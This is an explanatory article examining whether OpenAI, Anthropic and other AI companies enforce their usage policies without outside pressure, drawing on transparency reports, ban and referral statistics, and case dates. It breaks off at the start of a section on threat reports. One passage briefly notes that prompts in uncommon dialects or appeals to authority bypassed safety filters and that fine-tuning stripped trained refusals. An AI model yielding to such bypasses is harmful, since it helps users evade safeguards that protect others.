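# Do AI companies enforce their own usage policies without outside pressure?

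## What a usage policy is and how a company enforces one

AI companies publish rules about what people may do with their products. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its rules usage policies. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, calls its rules a Usage Policy or an acceptable use policy. The rules forbid uses such as writing malware, planning violence, running scams and sexualising children. The company that writes the rules usually also decides when someone has broken them and what happens then. The question is whether companies act on violations of their own accord, or mainly after a journalist, a plaintiff or a regulator has drawn attention to them.

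### The legal form

A list of forbidden uses has no legal force on its own. Klyman (2024) explains in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that a developer makes the list binding by putting it into a contract, either the terms of service for an app or online service or the copyright licence under which people download a model. (Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT.) OpenAI has two such contracts, the Terms of Use for individuals and the Services Agreement for businesses and developers, according to the *OpenAI Transparency Report*, a set of disclosures that OpenAI submitted to Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who reach Claude through a cloud provider, an authorised reseller or another firm's software.

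These contracts bind the user and mostly reserve powers for the company. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it "may" warn the user or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access, but it has no duty to do so. Both companies can also agree to different terms with government customers.

A usage policy sets rules for users, while a voluntary safety commitment is a public promise about safety that a company makes without any law requiring it. For example, AI companies promised the White House that they would publicly report the "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" of their models. A company can keep that promise by publishing a usage policy and never enforcing it. Klyman points out that neither those commitments nor the EU's AI Act required anyone to enforce usage policies, though the Act makes developers disclose theirs to the EU's AI Office and to firms building on their models. Among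 the rules Klyman reviewed, China's 2023 measures on generative AI went further, obliging providers to warn users who break the law, limit the functions available to them or suspend their service.

Usage policies mostly set rules for users. A user who writes malware with Claude breaks Anthropic's Usage Policy, but Anthropic does not break the policy by overlooking the malware. Companies also include some promises of their own. Anthropic's policy, for example, says that the company "will" report child sexual abuse material to the authorities.

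Klyman argues that developers publish usage policies mainly to reduce their own legal, political and reputational risk, and that a policy moves responsibility onto users. Meta's Llama licences require users to indemnify Meta against claims that arise from their use of the model. A firm that publishes a policy and spends nothing on enforcement is no worse off for it. But Klyman also accepts that an unenforced policy may still do some good, because most people don't want to generate forbidden content and corporate lawyers tend to take licence terms seriously.

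### What the policies forbid

Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and counted 127 distinct restrictions across them. Companies have since rewritten many of these policies, so the counts are out of date, but they show how much developers differed when each wrote its own list. Anthropic's policy had 69 of the restrictions, OpenAI's had 46, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had six. All 30 developers banned illegal content. Twenty-six explicitly banned misinformation or disinformation, 21 did the same for harm to children or child sexual abuse material, and only seven mentioned weapons.

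Klyman takes misinformation's high rank as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. That may be right, but the gap between misinformation and child abuse material is smaller than it looks, because a general ban on illegal content already covers child abuse material.

A long list of restrictions is also poor evidence of strict enforcement. Developers who release their models for anyone to download had slightly longer lists on average (24.5 restrictions, against 20 for the rest), even though they can rarely enforce them against individuals. One of Klyman's explanations is that it is easy to prohibit something when nobody expects you to police it. Another is that many of these developers reuse standard licences that already include a list of restrictions.

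### The enforcement chain

Enforcement usually begins with software. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers (models that sort content into acceptable and suspect), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. Anthropic gives less detail and attributes "detection and monitoring" to its Safeguards Team. Some of its safeguards work in real time and block an answer before the user sees it. Anthropic adds that a block does not by itself mean the user violated the policy, so the number of answers a company blocks is a poor measure of the number of violations.

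Users can also get around the software. By 2024 researchers had shown that prompts that used uncommon dialects or appealed to authority could bypass safety filters, and that customers could remove a model's trained refusals by training it further. Klyman concluded that even developers who keep full control of their models probably could not enforce their policies in many cases.

A case can also start with a report from outside the company. OpenAI accepts notices from users and third parties and, "as appropriate", tells the person who complained whether it acted. Anthropic takes reports of harmful outputs by email or through a thumbs-down button. In its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report*, a filing under the EU's law on online services, Anthropic treats its own detection and users' reports as separate. The distinction matters because a ban that follows a complaint is not evidence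 that the company would have found the violation on its own.

People then review at least some of the flagged content. OpenAI writes that its team "may review flagged content", which doesn't specify how much of it they review. Anthropic's policy does not distinguish between what its software does and what its staff do.

OpenAI's sanctions include warning a user, limiting or closing an account, stopping someone from sharing content, and hiding a custom version of ChatGPT from its store. In choosing among them, it weighs legal requirements, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations. Companies differ in how certain they must be before acting. Anthropic reserves the right to act on suspicion, while Google notifies users once it has confirmed a violation. If violations are repeated, Google may remove access to the AI product or restrict the user's whole Google account, which for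 many people would be a much heavier penalty than losing a chatbot.

OpenAI users can appeal an enforcement action by email or through the company's support desk. OpenAI says it "may" reassess the case, and it promises to reverse the action if the appeal succeeds. It warns that people who misuse the complaints process may face action. Google puts an appeal link in the restriction notice. Anthropic's Usage Policy doesn't include an appeal route, so a banned user has to look for one elsewhere.

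The rarest step is police referral, in which a company tells police about a user on its own initiative. OpenAI does not include it in the list of enforcement actions on its moderation page. Both OpenAI and Anthropic do promise to report child sexual abuse. OpenAI reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, and Anthropic to "relevant authorities", including when a child may be at imminent risk. Neither company's usage policy gives a threshold for calling the police about a user who seems to be planning to kill somebody, so each company relies on internal judgement that outsiders cannot check against a published rule.

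More enforcement can also do harm. Detecting violations means reading people's conversations, and a data breach would expose more if companies monitored more closely. Strict rules also affect people who have good reasons to break them. Klyman gives the example of social services that try to make drug use less dangerous, and cites a finding that none of seven major developers fully exempted safety researchers from their policies. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to enforce their policies in such cases. OpenAI's policy still prohibits "unsolicited safety testing".

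### From registration to monitoring

OpenAI used to require developers to get its approval before launch, according to early entries in the changelog at the foot of its *Usage policies* (2026). In February 2021 it clarified that it did not allow tweet and Instagram generators, and later that year it revised its list of uses that it almost always approved. In March 2022 it reorganised the document around "App Review". From 25 October 2022, developers who complied with the policies no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application. On 9 November, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI stopped requiring registration and announced that it would monitor for violations with automated and manual methods.

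OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications, according to a notice that a developer copied into a thread on the company's forum, *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. The company said that monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively and would reduce "up-front friction for developers".

The first reason is plausible. A review before launch covers only what the developer declares, and the developer can change the product the next day, whereas monitoring covers what people actually do with it. But under registration OpenAI had to look at every case, because an applicant was waiting for an answer. With monitoring, it looks at what its detectors flag or what someone reports, and if it fails to look, no applicant is waiting and the failure isn't visible.

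OpenAI has since brought back prior approval for some customers. From 20 November 2026, it requires review of platforms that give third parties direct access to its models, and of national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses. Ordinary apps with an OpenAI model built in do not need this review.

### What a company can see

The rule for access platforms probably has to do with how much a company can observe, which depends on how the model reaches the user. A company can observe the most in its own consumer app, where it runs the model, holds the account and can connect one conversation with the next. But OpenAI told the Stanford researchers that it keeps deleted or unsaved ChatGPT conversations for up to 30 days, unless the law requires longer, so it may have nothing left to review if a complaint arrives after three months.

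An application programming interface, or API, lets another firm's software send requests to an AI company's model. The AI company still receives the prompts and produces the answers, but the account belongs to the other firm, and the people typing are that firm's customers. If one of them is dangerous, the AI company may know only that a harmful request came through the firm's account. Closing the account would cut off all the firm's other customers too. OpenAI keeps API traffic for up to 30 days, and some customers can ask it to retain nothing, which would leave a human reviewer very little to examine.

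When a developer sells access to its model through a reseller or cloud platform, another company stands between the developer and the user. The platform has its own rules, and Klyman doubted that platforms had the expertise to apply a stricter developer's rules as well. In 2024, for instance, Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven developers, and Anthropic's policy differed substantially from the other six. Klyman found little evidence that platforms had built tools to enforce each developer's policy separately. Anthropic's policy binds the end user in these arrangements, but Anthropic has limited ability to enforce it against users it cannot see. Unauthorised resale makes enforcement even harder. Anthropic now prohibits services that route requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent which product is sending them.

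Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can no longer see most use of the model. Anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machine, where the developer has no account to close and no logs to read. If another firm hosts the model, only that firm can monitor the traffic. The developer is left with the licence, which is weaker than it looks. It is unclear whether copyright protects model weights, and if it does not, a copyright licence has little legal basis. Klyman also cites an argument that developers cannot sue people who received the model from somebody else. A cautious company will probably obey the licence anyway, but a fraudster has no particular reason to.

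The question of whether a company enforces its policy without outside pressure therefore makes sense for ChatGPT or the Claude app, but it barely applies to a downloaded copy of Llama.

### How much companies disclose about enforcement

The Stanford center began rating companies on their openness in 2023, with the first Foundation Model Transparency Index. All ten developers in the index published their prohibited uses. Klyman reported in a companion post, also titled *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, that three of the ten disclosed how they enforced these prohibitions and two gave users a justification when they enforced them. A year later, ten of 14 developers disclosed at least some high-level detail about enforcement. At that time, Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

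*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies in December 2025. It gave up to five points for disclosures about usage policies: two for stating who may use the model and for what, and one each for enforcement methods, enforcement statistics and regional differences in the policy. The average company earned 69% of these points, and Anthropic earned all of them. Every company earned the first two, so Meta, with 40%, earned none of the other three, and OpenAI, with 60%, earned one.

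The three editions are not comparable enough to show a trend. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to file reports, and gave credit for facts that companies first revealed there. In 2025 they dropped the questions about justification and appeals and added the one about statistics. The share of contacted companies that agreed to file a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Anthropic did not file one in 2025, so the researchers assembled its entry from public documents. Points are given only for disclosure, so a company with a weak system could earn full marks by describing it accurately.

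A second review, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), covers 13 organisations. The nonprofit found moderate progress among the leading companies in reporting incidents and policy violations, and limited progress among the rest. Providers report child sexual abuse material, but the public does not know how common other kinds of misuse are. Without that figure, a small number of bans could mean either that few people break the rules or that the company catches few of those who do.

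## How to tell unprompted enforcement from enforcement under pressure

A count of bans also combines bans that began with the company's own software and bans that followed a complaint or a reporter's call. To separate them, a reader has to find the dates in individual cases.

### Five dates

For each case, write down when:

1. the company published the rule that the user broke;
2. the company first knew of the violation;
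3. outsiders exposed it;
4. the company acted;
5. the company changed the rule, or the system that had let the violation through.

The second date is usually the hardest to establish, because "the company knew" can mean that a classifier gave a conversation a high score, that a reviewer read it, or that an executive heard about it. The US Environmental Protection Agency had to settle the same point for its Audit Policy, which reduces penalties for firms that find and report their own violations. Under the policy, a firm has discovered a violation once any officer, director, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that one may have occurred. By that standard, an AI company knows as soon as a junior reviewer has read the conversation, even if the reviewer tells no one senior. A software flag that nobody has read probably doesn't count, but its date is worth recording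 too, because a flag left unread for six weeks may indicate a shortage of reviewers.

Complaints need a standard as well. The EU's Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, treats a provider as knowing about illegal content if it receives a notice from which a diligent provider could see, without detailed legal examination, that the content is illegal. The same test works for usage policies, with a company's response time counted only from a complaint precise enough to meet it.

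The date of exposure is the date the company learned that outsiders knew. This is often before publication, because reporters normally ask for comment first and lawyers send letters before they sue. If we went by the publication date, a company that closed an account the evening before an article appeared would seem to have acted unprompted, even if a reporter had already asked about the account.

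The rule can also be hard to find, because companies spread their rules over several documents. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, read 27 public documents from six American AI companies to find out when each would report a user to the police. Some companies had a narrow safety notice alongside a much broader privacy policy, and none stated which took precedence. Changes can also appear first outside these documents. OpenAI described looser criteria for police referral in a letter to the Canadian government before it put them in a public notice, and it did not include them in its next privacy policy. An archive of old usage policies would not have shown this change.

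If the company never acted, leave the fourth date blank and keep the case. Dropping it would remove the worst failures from the record.

### Four classes of response

Enforcement is unprompted if the company found the violation itself and acted before any outsider raised it. It is prompted if the company acted after a press report, complaint, lawsuit or official inquiry, and compelled if a law, regulator or court required the action. A company can also rewrite the rule so that the conduct no longer breaks it. In January 2024, for example, OpenAI reportedly deleted a line that prohibited "military and warfare" uses, a change that Klyman links to partnerships with militaries.

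The EU's Digital Services Act already makes nearly this distinction. It requires providers to report separately on orders from authorities, notices from outsiders and moderation on their own initiative. When a hosting service restricts a user, it must also tell the user, where relevant, whether it acted on a notice or investigated voluntarily.

These records would be close to ideal if the labels were reliable, but the companies apply the labels themselves. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared two official records for the second half of 2025: a public database with an entry for each moderation decision, and the platforms' own summary reports. In the database, actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms made up more than 99% of entries for Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and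 TikTok. But YouTube reported about 30 million such actions in its summary, excluding advertisements, and only 170,000 in the database. LinkedIn reported 4 million in its summary and 150,000 in the database. Even consistent counts would not show whether a company acted without outside pressure. A newspaper article is not a formal notice, so a company that purged accounts the day after a damaging story could still record the purge as its own initiative.

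Compelled action can look voluntary from the outside. American law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, so the report is compelled even if the company chose to look for the material. Similarly, the EPA gives a firm no credit for "voluntary" discovery if it found the violation through monitoring that the law required. Whether a report is compelled can also depend on location. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. If a chatbot counts as a hosting service, the same kind of report could be voluntary in Florida but compelled in France.

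### Splitting a case into stages

A single label rarely fits a whole case, because a company can be quick at one step and late at another, so it is useful to classify detection, sanction, referral and repair separately. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI detected and suspended the account months before its owner killed eight people, but did not tell the police at the time.

In one Florida case, according to the arrest report, a woman told Claude on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Constantin (2026) reports in *'You are never truly anonymous'* that Anthropic's automated monitoring detected the messages and that human reviewers then reported them to law enforcement. WINK News, a local station, first reported the arrest on 30 September, and court records list a felony charge filed the same day.

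Anthropic's reviewers must have read the messages and contacted the police between 26 and 30 September, before any known press interest, though the exact dates are not public. Detection and referral therefore appear to have been unprompted. Anthropic's privacy policy of 10 September already allowed the referral, since it permits disclosure to prevent serious harm. Sanction and repair have to be left blank because Anthropic had not commented publicly by early October, and the coverage does not show whether it closed the account or changed its systems.

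The referral could be unprompted and still be wrong. According to the sheriff, the woman later said that she used AI like a "diary", and the charge against her doesn't prove that she is guilty. The dates only show who started the process, so a company that reported every angry user to the police would also count as acting unprompted.

Speed also matters, but AI companies have no general timetable like the EPA's, which gives firms 21 days to disclose a violation and, in most cases, 60 days to correct it. A single deadline would make little sense for AI companies, since 21 days is reasonable for acting on a spam network but far too long for acting on a threat to shoot someone.

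### Anticipated pressure

Suppose a company's lawyers expect a lawsuit, so the company bans a group of users before anyone complains. The ban would look unprompted if judged only by its timing, even though outside pressure caused it.

There is good evidence that firms behave this way. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models firms as restraining themselves just enough that consumers no longer find it worth campaigning for regulation. It then uses membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and shows that firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals where that threat grew.

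The strategy may well succeed. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek much stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. The experiments concerned environmental rules, but an AI company that hopes to avoid legislation has the same reason to enforce its usage policies before it is pressed to.

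Anticipation also makes simple before-and-after comparisons unreliable. Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting pre-trends as anticipation*, point out that when behaviour changes before a law takes effect, people may be responding to the law they expect. An earlier version, *Accounting for Anticipation Effects* (2010), examined how limits on malpractice lawsuits affected the supply of doctors and found that allowing for anticipation doubled the estimated effect. Attributing to a law only what companies do after it takes effect will therefore probably understate the law's influence and overstate how much enforcement was unprompted.

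The European Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and the strictest obligations of the Digital Services Act will apply to it by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. If OpenAI introduces a new safeguard between those dates, the deadline may be the reason even though it hasn't yet passed.

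It is best to keep the label "unprompted", which describes who raised the violation, and to note separately which laws and lawsuits were pending. Researchers can then check whether the company enforces the rule equally in countries where no law is expected, and whether it keeps enforcing the rule after a bill fails. If enforcement rises and falls with the legal threat, the threat probably explains much of the enforcement. If enforcement stays level, the company may have reasons of its own, but this comparison can't rule out fear of bad publicity, which is present everywhere.

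### When action follows exposure

Public exposure does not necessarily cause the actions a company takes afterward. The company may have been investigating for weeks when the reporter called, or a repair that took engineers three months may happen to be ready the day after an article appears.

The time between a company learning of a violation and the violation becoming public helps show what prompted enforcement. If the company knew for a year, did nothing, and then acted within a day of an article exposing the violation, the exposure is by far the most likely cause. If the company learned of the violation from the article, its detection was weak, and a quick response is little evidence of its willingness to act. Labeling both cases "prompted" hides this difference, which matters for choosing a remedy because better software could fix weak detection but not a failure to act on known violations.

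Comparing exposed violations with similar ones that nobody exposed can help show whether a company acted under pressure. Suppose a journalist names 20 fraudulent accounts out of a network of 100. If the company closes those 20 and leaves the other 80 running, it was responding to the article. If it had already closed half the network before the article appeared, its claim that it was already investigating is believable. If it closes all 100 the following week, the reason is unclear, since the article may have started a wider investigation or coincided with one already under way.

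The EPA uses this kind of comparison in its policy. To qualify, a firm must find and disclose a violation before a regulator would probably have identified it through the regulator's own investigation or a third party's information. A firm that discloses a violation the night before an inspection therefore gains nothing by being first. By the same standard, an AI company that acted just before a news story it knew was coming would not count as enforcing its policies unprompted.

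### Quiet successes and uncaught violations

Even accurately dated public cases can mislead, because successes and failures do not become public at the same rate. If a company bans a fraudster and nobody is hurt, neither the company nor the fraudster has much reason to tell a newspaper.

Suppose a company deals with 1,000 violations, 950 of them internally and 50 after exposure through a private complaint or a news story. Ten of the internal cases and 40 of the others become public.

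| Invented example | Handled internally | Handled after exposure | Share prompted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All violations the company handled | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Cases that became public | 10 | 40 | 80% |

A reader who classified all 50 public cases correctly would conclude that the company acted under pressure in four cases out of five, when the true share is one in twenty. In this example, a case handled after exposure is 76 times as likely to become public as one handled internally. Collecting more news stories wouldn't help, because they would have the same bias. Outsiders can't correct for it because they don't know how many internal cases there were. The Florida referral is the kind of case that usually stays hidden, and it became public because it ended in an arrest.

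Violations that nobody catches bias the results the other way, in the company's favor. If the invented example included 4,000 more of these, the company could still truthfully report that 95% of its enforcement was unprompted, but it would have dealt with only 950 of 5,000 violations on its own, or 19%.

Rosen (2021), Facebook's vice president of integrity, wrote in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that the company's systems had found over 97% of the hate speech it removed before users reported it, up from 23.6% when it began publishing the figure. In the same year, an internal study estimated that Facebook might be acting on "as little as 3-5% of hate", according to *Whistleblower*, a CBS News interview with the former employee Frances Haugen. Both figures can be true because the 97% is a share of the hate speech Facebook removed, while the 3–5% is a share of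 all the hate speech on the platform.

Rosen acknowledged that the 97% "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and argued for measuring prevalence instead, which is the share of content views that are of hate speech. Facebook put it at 0.05%. Prevalence is a fair measure for a social network, where a hateful post that nobody sees does little damage, but it works badly for chatbots, because a conversation about planning an attack may be dangerous even if only one person sees it. The nearest equivalent for chatbots would be the share of conversations that break the rules, estimated by having people review a random sample.

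Recall, the share of violations that a detection system catches, is more useful than the proactive rate. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook reported recall of 0.52 for its automated moderation in the second half of 2025, which means the software missed nearly half of the violations. Facebook also reported accuracy of 1.00. When almost all content is harmless, a system can be right nearly every time and still miss a large share of the violations, so a company that publishes only its accuracy discloses very little.

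### What evidence would count

To show that enforcement was unprompted, a company would need to keep a complete log of when each action happened and what prompted it, and let an outsider check a random sample against the underlying records. A few success stories chosen by the company are weak evidence. To show that a rule was rewritten, it is enough to have dated copies of the old and new text and proof that the conduct continued. Compelled action can normally be traced to a statute, an order or a settlement, and if the company acts only where that document applies, that is further evidence of compulsion.

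Internal documents are the best evidence that enforcement was prompted by outside pressure, because they can show when staff learned of a violation and why they acted. A message telling a team to close an account because a reporter is asking about it would settle the question. Documents can also reveal decisions not to enforce, which outsiders could hardly discover. One internal report, quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, said that a programme called XCheck shielded selected high-profile Facebook users from most enforcement in 2020. The company was reviewing less than 10% of the content concerned. A spokesman replied that XCheck was an extra step to help Facebook enforce its policies accurately.

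Whistleblowers can explain what such documents meant to the people who wrote them, but they also choose which ones to copy. Haugen's lawyers argued that Facebook had misled its investors, so they had no reason to include documents that made the company look diligent. An outsider who obtains one damaging document should ask for the rest of the series.

Random outside tests avoid this selection bias. Suppose testers open 200 accounts, break a randomly chosen rule with each and tell nobody. If the company acts on 30 within a month, its unprompted catch rate for such violations is about 15%, plus or minus five percentage points. The testers can then report a random half of the remaining 170 through the ordinary complaint form. If the company closes 60 of the 85 reported accounts and five of the 85 unreported ones, the complaints caused most of the difference, because the testers chose at random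 which accounts to report.

Testing enforcement with staged misuse has limits, because staged misuse may be easier or harder to spot than real misuse. Testers should not invent a murder plot to see whether a company reports it to the police. They could also lose their accounts if the company's policy bans unsolicited testing, as OpenAI's does.

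## What the companies' own enforcement reports show

AI companies hold nearly all the evidence about their own enforcement, and Anthropic and OpenAI publish a fair amount of it. They release total numbers of bans or reports to authorities, and they describe selected cases of misuse they caught. These disclosures are the strongest evidence that companies enforce their rules unprompted, though outsiders can check little of what they report.

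### Anthropic's ban totals

In February 2025 Anthropic launched its Transparency Hub, web pages that include counts of banned accounts, appeals and reversals. The table combines figures from the first edition and those of August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The two percentage columns are calculated from Anthropic's rounded figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per ban | Overturn rate |
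|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

In the second half of 2025, users filed 52,000 appeals against Anthropic's 1.45 million bans, or 3.6% of them. Anthropic granted 1,700 of the appeals, or 3.3%.

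In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day. Journalists, plaintiffs and regulators can't have reported more than a tiny fraction of those, and users seem unlikely to have complained at that rate either. Anthropic's own systems must have started most of the cases, so the company does at least some enforcement without being publicly embarrassed into it.

Anthropic doesn't break its bans down by reason, so it is much harder to tell which rules it was enforcing. A ban for running an extortion scheme counts the same as a ban for signing up from a country where Claude is unavailable. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Even if the study left out nine in ten such accounts, cyber misuse would account for less than 1% of the bans in that period.

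The periods may not be comparable either. Until August 2025, Anthropic described the bans as enforcement of its Usage Policy. From January 2026, the description also included breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. Anthropic may have begun counting more kinds of ban, or it may have always counted them and only corrected the wording. But the new description applies to both of the last two rows, so the change doesn't explain why bans rose almost eightfold between them.

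Networks of fake accounts may explain some of the increase. Anthropic accused the Chinese lab Moonshot AI of sending almost 300,000 requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). But the whole increase would require about 1,850 networks of that size.

The 3.3% overturn rate doesn't show what share of all bans were mistakes, because more than 96% of banned accounts never appealed. If the same share of those bans were wrong, Anthropic would have made about 47,000 mistakes in the second half of 2025 while correcting 1,700. The true number may well be lower, because people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. It could also be higher, because Anthropic judges the appeals itself and some innocent users give up.

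In early 2026 the overturn rate tripled. Anthropic may have banned people more carelessly, reviewed appeals more generously, or banned more people for things they could easily disprove, such as being in the wrong country. These explanations have very different implications for users, but Anthropic hasn't published enough information to choose between them.

A rising number of bans also doesn't show that Anthropic catches a larger share of violations. It may have more users, or the same spammers may be opening more accounts. A company can also ban more people while leaving part of its traffic without an important safeguard. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts. About 50,000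 people had access to those platforms. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the gap in its risk report, but nobody could have inferred it from the ban totals.

### What the EU filings add

Both companies' EU filings separate own-initiative moderation from action on outside notices, but Anthropic's hub does not. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* defines own-initiative moderation as action taken without a prior order or notice, but says these measures reflect "both proactive and reactive enforcement". Readers therefore can't treat the own-initiative column as a count of unprompted enforcement.

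According to the letter, OpenAI received no orders from EU member states in 2025 under the law's provisions on illegal content and user information, so no such order compelled any of the moderation it reported.

In the spreadsheets accompanying its filing, OpenAI counts removing a custom chatbot from view and closing its maker's account as two actions on one piece of content. It also counts warnings as suspensions, so the suspension total includes people who never lost access. A median response time of zero hours means between one and 30 minutes. The filing covers ChatGPT, its search function, custom GPTs, the developer forum and the first version of the video generator Sora, but does not list the API.

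Anthropic's filing is narrower, covering May to December 2025 and only the Claude.ai features that fall under the EU law. Anthropic complains that the official template doesn't always suit such a service. The filing also includes web addresses that Anthropic's search provider blocked on Anthropic's instructions. Subtracting these figures from the worldwide ban total therefore wouldn't show how many bans began with a complaint.

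### Reports of child sexual abuse material

OpenAI's reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) have increased even faster than Anthropic's bans. The 2024 figures below come from Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025), a digest of an Ars Technica article. The later figures are from OpenAI's report for 2025 and its *Trust & transparency* page.

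| January–June | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

Between 2024 and 2025 the number of reports rose 79-fold, but the number of pieces of content in them rose 23-fold. The average report contained more than three pieces of content in 2024 and about one in 2025, so some of the rise in reports probably reflects a change in how OpenAI grouped content into reports. From 2025 to 2026 both numbers grew by about 69%.

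Neither column shows the number of offenders. OpenAI may submit several reports about one user or one image, and its count includes the supplements it sends when it has more to add about an especially serious case. The same image can also appear in several accounts.

The American reporting duty doesn't require companies to search for this material. A company that stopped scanning uploads would report far fewer cases and still comply with the law, so a low count doesn't prove that a service has little of the material.

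Anthropic's own figures show how hard it is to attribute a rise to better detection. It reported 421 pieces of content in the second half of 2024, 613 in the next six months and 5,005 in the six months after that. Around the time of the big jump, it added classifiers that can recognise new abuse images to its existing hash-matching. The classifiers look like the obvious explanation. But when Anthropic first published a breakdown, for the first half of 2026, hash-matching accounted for 12,614 of 15,079 reports and the classifier for new material for only 2,018. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers to children, and Anthropic doesn't explain the remaining 254. The older method was still finding most of the material, so heavier use of Claude or wider scanning probably mattered more. (The 2026 total is also in reports, while the earlier ones are in pieces of content.)

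OpenAI's increase was part of a broader rise. According to Briefly, NCMEC found that reports related to generative AI rose by 1,325% between 2023 and 2024.

These counts are easier to check than ban totals because NCMEC, an outside body, receives every report. NCMEC reviews the reports, passes them to the police, and publishes its own annual figures, most recently in its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, so it could notice if OpenAI exaggerated its total. No outside body receives a list of the accounts that Anthropic bans.

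### Counts of police referrals

OpenAI published its first count of police referrals on 30 October 2026. It had made more than 200 in the third quarter of the year. Anthropic's hub has no equivalent figure.

*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not name the countries or agencies that received the referrals, break the referrals down by type of threat, or say how many led to arrests. OpenAI also gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell how much referrals increased after it loosened its criteria. OpenAI described that change to the Canadian government after failing to refer the Tumbler Ridge user.

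OpenAI wrote that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer's lawyer denies his client's guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies.

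According to Rijo, the farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August. That puts the arrest around 20 June, and the referral must have come before it. So one of the two examples OpenAI gave for its third-quarter figure appears to belong to the second quarter. This leaves even less public evidence about the 200, though it doesn't cast doubt on the referral itself.

The most useful figure would be the share of users banned for violence whom a company also reported to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), posted in April, says the company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", a threshold that its usage policy doesn't give. It adds that OpenAI doesn't report most of its bans for violence to the police. OpenAI publishes the number of referrals it makes, but not how many people it bans for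 violence or for anything else. Anthropic publishes its bans but not its referrals, so nobody can calculate the share for either company from the published figures.

Some serious cases never reach the authorities. From the summer of 2025 onwards, hundreds of people asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that The Decoder summarised. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report any of the incidents to the authorities, and had no legal duty to. Some of the users may have been students or novelists. Still, someone who saw only the suspensions would have credited OpenAI with enforcing its policies unprompted, without learning that it chose not to report the users.

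OpenAI also publishes the number of requests it receives from police and governments, which are different because the authorities start the process. In the first half of 2026, it received 620 requests for account details, 146 for conversation content and 28 emergency requests. In the previous six months, it received 224, 75 and 10 respectively, and disclosed data in response to only one of the 10 emergency requests.

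*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which a user fixates on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the accounts of users who keep returning to the subject. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027 with a report on the second half of 2026. It has promised "relevant data" but hasn't committed to publishing counts of bans, referrals or ended conversations.

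### Cases the companies found themselves

Both companies also publish threat reports, which describe individual cases of misuse. These reports are more useful than totals for judging who acted first, at least when they include dates.

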